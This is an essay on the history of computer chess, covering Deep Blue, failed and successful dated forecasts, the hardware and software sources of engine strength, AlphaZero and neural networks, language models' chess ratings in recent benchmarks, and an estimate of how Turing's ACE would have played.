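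The Deep Blue team's slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips in each, which together searched an average of 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's speed at two positions a second and admired human champions for holding out so long. By that estimate, Deep Blue searched 100 million times as fast as Kasparov, and it won their six-game match by one point.

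Deep Blue used the same basic method as Turing's hand simulations. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* calls it just a much faster version of them, but speed was only part of the design, and the slides describe chip speed as "secondary". The team wanted each chip to evaluate every feature of a position that chess books discuss, and added terms for the known weaknesses of computers. They tuned this evaluation rule largely by hand, with help from grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

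Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. For example, it extended the search along a line when one reply was far better than all the alternatives, because a player with only one good move may be in trouble. These extensions let it search forcing sequences deeply without searching everything to the same depth. It also had a library of opening moves, as Shannon had suggested in 1950, and its knight sacrifice on move 8 of the last game came from this library.

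Deep Blue still made serious mistakes. In the second game, one of its last moves probably allowed Kasparov to force a draw, but he assumed that it had calculated everything, did not look for the draw, and resigned. Analysts had found the likely draw by the next day.

### Forecasts with dates

Turing gave no date, so nobody could call his forecast late. Others took more of a risk.

| Forecast | Outcome |
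|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world champion within ten years | Kasparov lost to Deep Blue after almost forty |
| Stein and Ulam, 1957: master chess is at least 20 years away | Correct; Belle took about 25 |
| John McCarthy, 1968: a program will beat David Levy within ten years | Levy won in 1978 and lost in 1989 |
| Monty Newborn, 1984: computers will be supreme in five years | Too early |
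| Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, 1984: about the end of the century | About right |
| Tony Marsland, 1984: never, or not until we know the limits of human skill | Too pessimistic |

The best-known of these forecasts failed badly. At a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon and Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They published the forecast in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), along with three others on mathematics, music and psychology, and added the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once, and in *Letter to the Editor* (1958) Simon and Newell summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". When the ten years ran out, the obstacle was the strength of the programs, not the rules. The leading one, Mac Hack,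 was still far below championship level.

Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the best human player, which many people still doubted decades later. They were wrong about the date and the method. They expected progress from programs that solved problems as people do, and wrote such a chess program with their colleague Cliff Shaw. It took more than an hour per move. The strongest programs instead searched far more positions than any person could.

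Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) suggests that experts may be too excited by their field's advances to see how hard the remaining problems are. That may explain Simon and Newell's predictions, but Stein and Ulam were just as close to the work and made a sound forecast in the same year. They had watched their own program struggle on a 6×6 board. Simon never conceded that he had been too optimistic. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

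David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. By Levy's account in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and McCarthy split the stake with Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague. Two more people later bet against Levy.

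Levy won his bet in Toronto in 1978 with a 3½–1½ victory over Chess 4.7, which ran on a Cyber 176 mainframe. He lost one game. Because programs were improving so fast, he agreed to renew the bet for only five years instead of ten. He beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. Deep Thought did not beat him until December 1989, also by 4–0, so he would probably have won a second ten-year bet too.

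## After 1997: how machines came to play so well

Turing thought that playing very good chess would require intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would occasionally make serious mistakes. One objection is that Deep Blue won by speed and showed no intelligence. The linguist Noam Chomsky had already made this point in 1993, comparing a computer beating a grandmaster to a bulldozer winning a weight-lifting competition. Jack Copeland quotes him in the introduction to Turing's essay "Chess" and largely agrees. Copeland writes that computer chess improved much more through hardware engineering than through advances in artificial intelligence (AI), and that researchers learned little or nothing about human thought from the projects that led to Deep Blue.

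### Speed and software

Turing gave speed as the reason a program could outplay its author, although by his figures it allowed only one extra half-move. Chomsky later gave a different explanation. Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover* quotes him saying it was obvious in 1950 that, given enough time and energy, a program could beat a grandmaster if a hundred grandmasters spent years working it out. A program made that way would rely on stored human chess knowledge rather than raw power.

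Chess programmers had already argued around 1990 about how far deeper search could take a program, as Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Hans Berliner's group played programs against themselves and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, which later built Deep Blue, projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 half-moves, with extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan thinks Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

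Later experimenters could separate software from hardware by running new programs with very little computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a blog post of 2021, did this with Stockfish 8, a free chess engine from 2016. The author kept halving the number of positions it could search and estimated its rating each time. Here is every fourth step:

| Positions searched per move | Estimated Elo rating |
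|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Stockfish 8 was roughly as strong as Kasparov when it searched 68,300 positions a move, whereas Deep Blue searched 36 billion in three minutes. The comparison with Kasparov is loose, because Stockfish's rating comes from games between engines, and such ratings don't connect well with human ratings. But even if Stockfish needed a hundred times as many positions to match him, better software had replaced most of the searching.

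An earlier post by the same author, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994. The 2021 post moved the date to 1997, still about nine years before PCs running the programs of their own time reached that level. Both dates are uncertain because the author could match search speeds to early computers only to within a factor of a few.

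*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) estimated how much of the more recent progress came from hardware and how much from software. Between 2013 and 2021, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the 2013 version eight times as much computing closed 30 to 50 per cent of its rating gap to the 2021 version, depending on how the author measured the gap. Software therefore accounted for the other 50 to 70 per cent, at least in the fast games tested. Regan cites a cruder experiment in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

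Copeland's judgement therefore fits the years up to 1997 better than the years since. Fast hardware still matters, however, because developers now tune their evaluation rules by playing huge numbers of test games. Better software also doesn't address his other complaint, that computer chess has taught people little about how they think.

### Shortcuts that can fail

Much of the software gain came from pruning that can sometimes discard the right move. The leading programs of the 1970s and 1980s had given up selective search for that reason, but modern engines use a version of it again. Regan singles out two of their heuristics.

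In late move reduction, the engine ranks moves using its previous, shallower search. It then searches the top few to full depth and the rest less deeply. A winning sacrifice tends to start low in the ranking because it loses material. If the engine searches low-ranked moves to only half the normal depth, it won't find a checkmate ten half-moves away until its normal depth reaches twenty.

The other heuristic is the null move, in which the engine tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position is still good after the opponent has moved twice in a row, the engine stops examining that line, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move leaves the player worse off than passing would.

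With alpha-beta pruning alone, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about six. Late move reduction can bring this below two. Over twenty half-moves, a factor of six gives nearly four million billion positions and a factor of two gives about a million. Programmers accept the risk of an occasional oversight because the extra depth improves play far more than the oversights harm it. The risk is also smaller than in the early selective programs, since the engine keeps deepening its search and can examine a neglected move properly later, if time allows.

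If Copeland and Proudfoot are right that Turing had heuristic search in mind, this is very close to the trade-off in his ACE report, in which a machine could show intelligence at the risk of occasional serious mistakes. On their reading, Turing meant the use of fallible shortcuts when he wrote of intelligence, so much of the progress since 1997 counts as progress in intelligence, whether or not people think that way.

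The Lomonosov tables, kept in Moscow, now let machines play perfectly in every position with seven pieces or fewer, including one win that takes 545 moves. The tables occupy 140 terabytes, more than five billion times the memory Turing planned for the ACE. An engine that already estimates positions well with a full board gains little from perfect play near the end. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* puts the value of such tables at only about 50 rating points.

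### Machines that learned

Turing had wanted a machine that improved by experience, and in 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented one called AlphaZero. It started with the rules of chess and an untrained neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. For any position, the network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win.

AlphaZero then played against itself, using the network to decide which lines to search. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guesses, so training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as surprising that the same design also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), since programmers had always built a separate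 kind of program for each game.

AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero still won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72. Some people later contested the match conditions, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes. Better evidence for neural networks in chess came in 2020, when Stockfish's developers replaced their handwritten evaluation rule with a network small enough to consult millions of times a second. Today's Stockfish combines a neural network with the alpha-beta search it already used.

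Other researchers removed the search. In 2024 DeepMind released a network that chose strong moves by evaluating only the current position. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes it and a similar network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero as near-superhuman. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) lists the Leela network at 2987 on the rating scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 at fast chess.

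A bulldozer is a poor comparison for a program that beats grandmasters without looking ahead. Still, some of the calculation has moved from the game to the training, which takes orders of magnitude more computing than running the finished network. DeepMind's researchers called their method "amortized planning", meaning that the planning happens during training. There is also evidence that Leela's network learned to represent future moves, so it may do a little searching internally.

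### The strongest engines

People stopped being serious opponents for computers within about ten years of Deep Blue's victory. Regan's list of matches shows Vladimir Kramnik drawing 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov drawing two short matches in 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, a leading British grandmaster, 5½–½. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against human players.

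In July 2021 Stockfish 14 led the CCRL blitz list, an established ranking of engines, with a rating of 3745. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating is 2882. The two scales don't quite match, but if they did, he could expect to score about seven points in a thousand games against Stockfish. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, the Top Chess Engine Championship requires an estimated rating of at least 3000 to enter, so an engine of Kasparov's strength would not qualify.

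By October 2026 the reference version was Stockfish 18. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, used it to score every legal move in tens of thousands of positions from human games. Bhaskar and colleagues say researchers can treat a modern engine as an oracle if they let it search long enough.

### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models, like those behind chatbots, test Turing's idea differently. Developers train them mainly on text, not specifically to play chess, so any chess they play comes from a more general ability. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a Google product manager writes that the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", which mirrors human play. Google is describing its own products, but piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety do appear in the models' written reasoning,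 and Turing's 1953 rules gave points for versions of all three.

In 2025 many language models struggled to finish a game. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists some that lost every time because they failed to follow instructions. In *ChessArena* (2025), when OpenAI's o3 had no list of legal moves, 51 per cent of its answers were in the wrong format but only 1.6 per cent were illegal moves. A small model that the researchers had trained for chess had more trouble with legality than with format, and 31 per cent of its moves were illegal without the list. Every language model in the test ranked below Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players rated about 1100.

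In August 2025, Google and the data-science site Kaggle held a knockout exhibition between eight models, which o3 won. Kaggle also had each pair of models play at least 40 games without tools. Chessdom reports that, based on these games, o3 had an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, had one of 1395. By these estimates, o3 was already a little better than an average tournament player.

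Kaggle's next round included models available in February 2026. Under the rules described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it gave an invalid move, it could try again up to three times, without being told what was wrong, and after a fourth failure it lost the game. The ratings start from 0 for the weakest model, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

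| Model | Game Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |

Gemini 3 Pro's 1,089-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 means it should score more than 99 per cent against it. The models were about equal in the opening, where they can repeat familiar moves, but differed more in strength in the middle of the game. The weaker models also attempted more illegal moves as the game went on.

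In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues tested the newest models that have published ratings. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of different strengths. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201 on the Lichess scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. At its rating, Gemini would be expected to score about one point in 22 games against the median grandmaster.

The researchers also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and counted as a mistake any move that reduced the expected score by at least ten percentage points. Gemini made a mistake in 11 per cent of the positions, Sol in 13 per cent and Luna in 26 per cent. At Gemini's rate, a player would make four or five such mistakes in a 40-move game, which is more than "occasional" by a grandmaster's standards.

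Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2697 and can explain its moves in English, but it is not a general-purpose model. It joins a small language model to the Leela network, so its play draws on a chess engine's knowledge. Novaknown reports that the language model rates only 514 without the engine. That result comes from early in training, when the complete system was rated 1782, and 514 is the rating the test gave to any player that lost all 32 games. The engine is clearly essential, but the experiment can't show how much of the final strength it supplies. *CHSM8* (2026) measured QUEEN at 2354 on a different scale and found that 6 to 11 per cent of its answers were missing or illegal.

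Some language models can also keep notes and write code between games, which is a little like the machine Turing imagined altering its own instruction tables. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes how this went wrong for two of them. GPT-5.5 wrote notes and program checks to stop its knight from capturing a certain pawn too early. But its list of prepared opening moves ran before the checks, so it kept making the capture, and lost one game after doing so. GPT-5.6 Luna had a limited number of calls per game and tended to run out. To save calls, it gave itself an instruction to play the first legal move on the list, but it still ran out in some games.

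### Could the ACE have done it?

Nobody built the ACE to Turing's full specification, so the following figures are estimates. The design had about 25 kilobytes of memory, or 6,400 words. The ACE would have handled the 32 digits of a word one after another, at a million digits a second, so an addition would have taken 32 microseconds and the machine could have done at most about 31,000 additions a second.

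The ACE is best compared with early home chess computers. The Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters* gives the program Sargon, running on a Z80 processor, a rating of 1736 in 1980. In 1984 the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4 MHz 6502 processor, had a rating of 1631. Both processors could address at most 64 kilobytes at a time, about two and a half times the ACE's memory. A tightly written chess program would probably have fitted into the ACE.

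Speed was a bigger problem. A 6502 at 4 MHz carries out roughly a million simple instructions a second, about 30 times as many as the ACE at its best. With alpha-beta pruning, a 30-fold increase in speed lets a program search about two half-moves deeper. Ken Thompson found that each extra half-move added some 200 points to the rating of his program Belle, so the ACE would have been about 400 points weaker than the home computers. Its rating would have been about 1200 to 1300, roughly the same as Mac Hack's initial rating in 1967.

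The figure could be too high or too low. An ACE word held four times as many digits as a 6502's, and two words could mark all 64 squares, so one instruction could sometimes replace several. But the machine often had to wait, half a millisecond on average, for a word to come round in its mercury tube. A carelessly arranged program would have run about 15 times slower and lost another 300 points.

Turing set no time limit in the ACE report. Given an hour and a half per move instead of three minutes, the ACE might have played as well as the home computers of the early 1980s.

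Modern software would also have helped, if it could have fitted on the machine. Turing later estimated that a machine could list 30 moves in a second, or 5,400 positions in three minutes. Stockfish 8 plays at a rating of about 2000 when it searches that many, which is 200 points short of a master. This comparison is generous to the machine, because Stockfish does far more work on each position than listing it.
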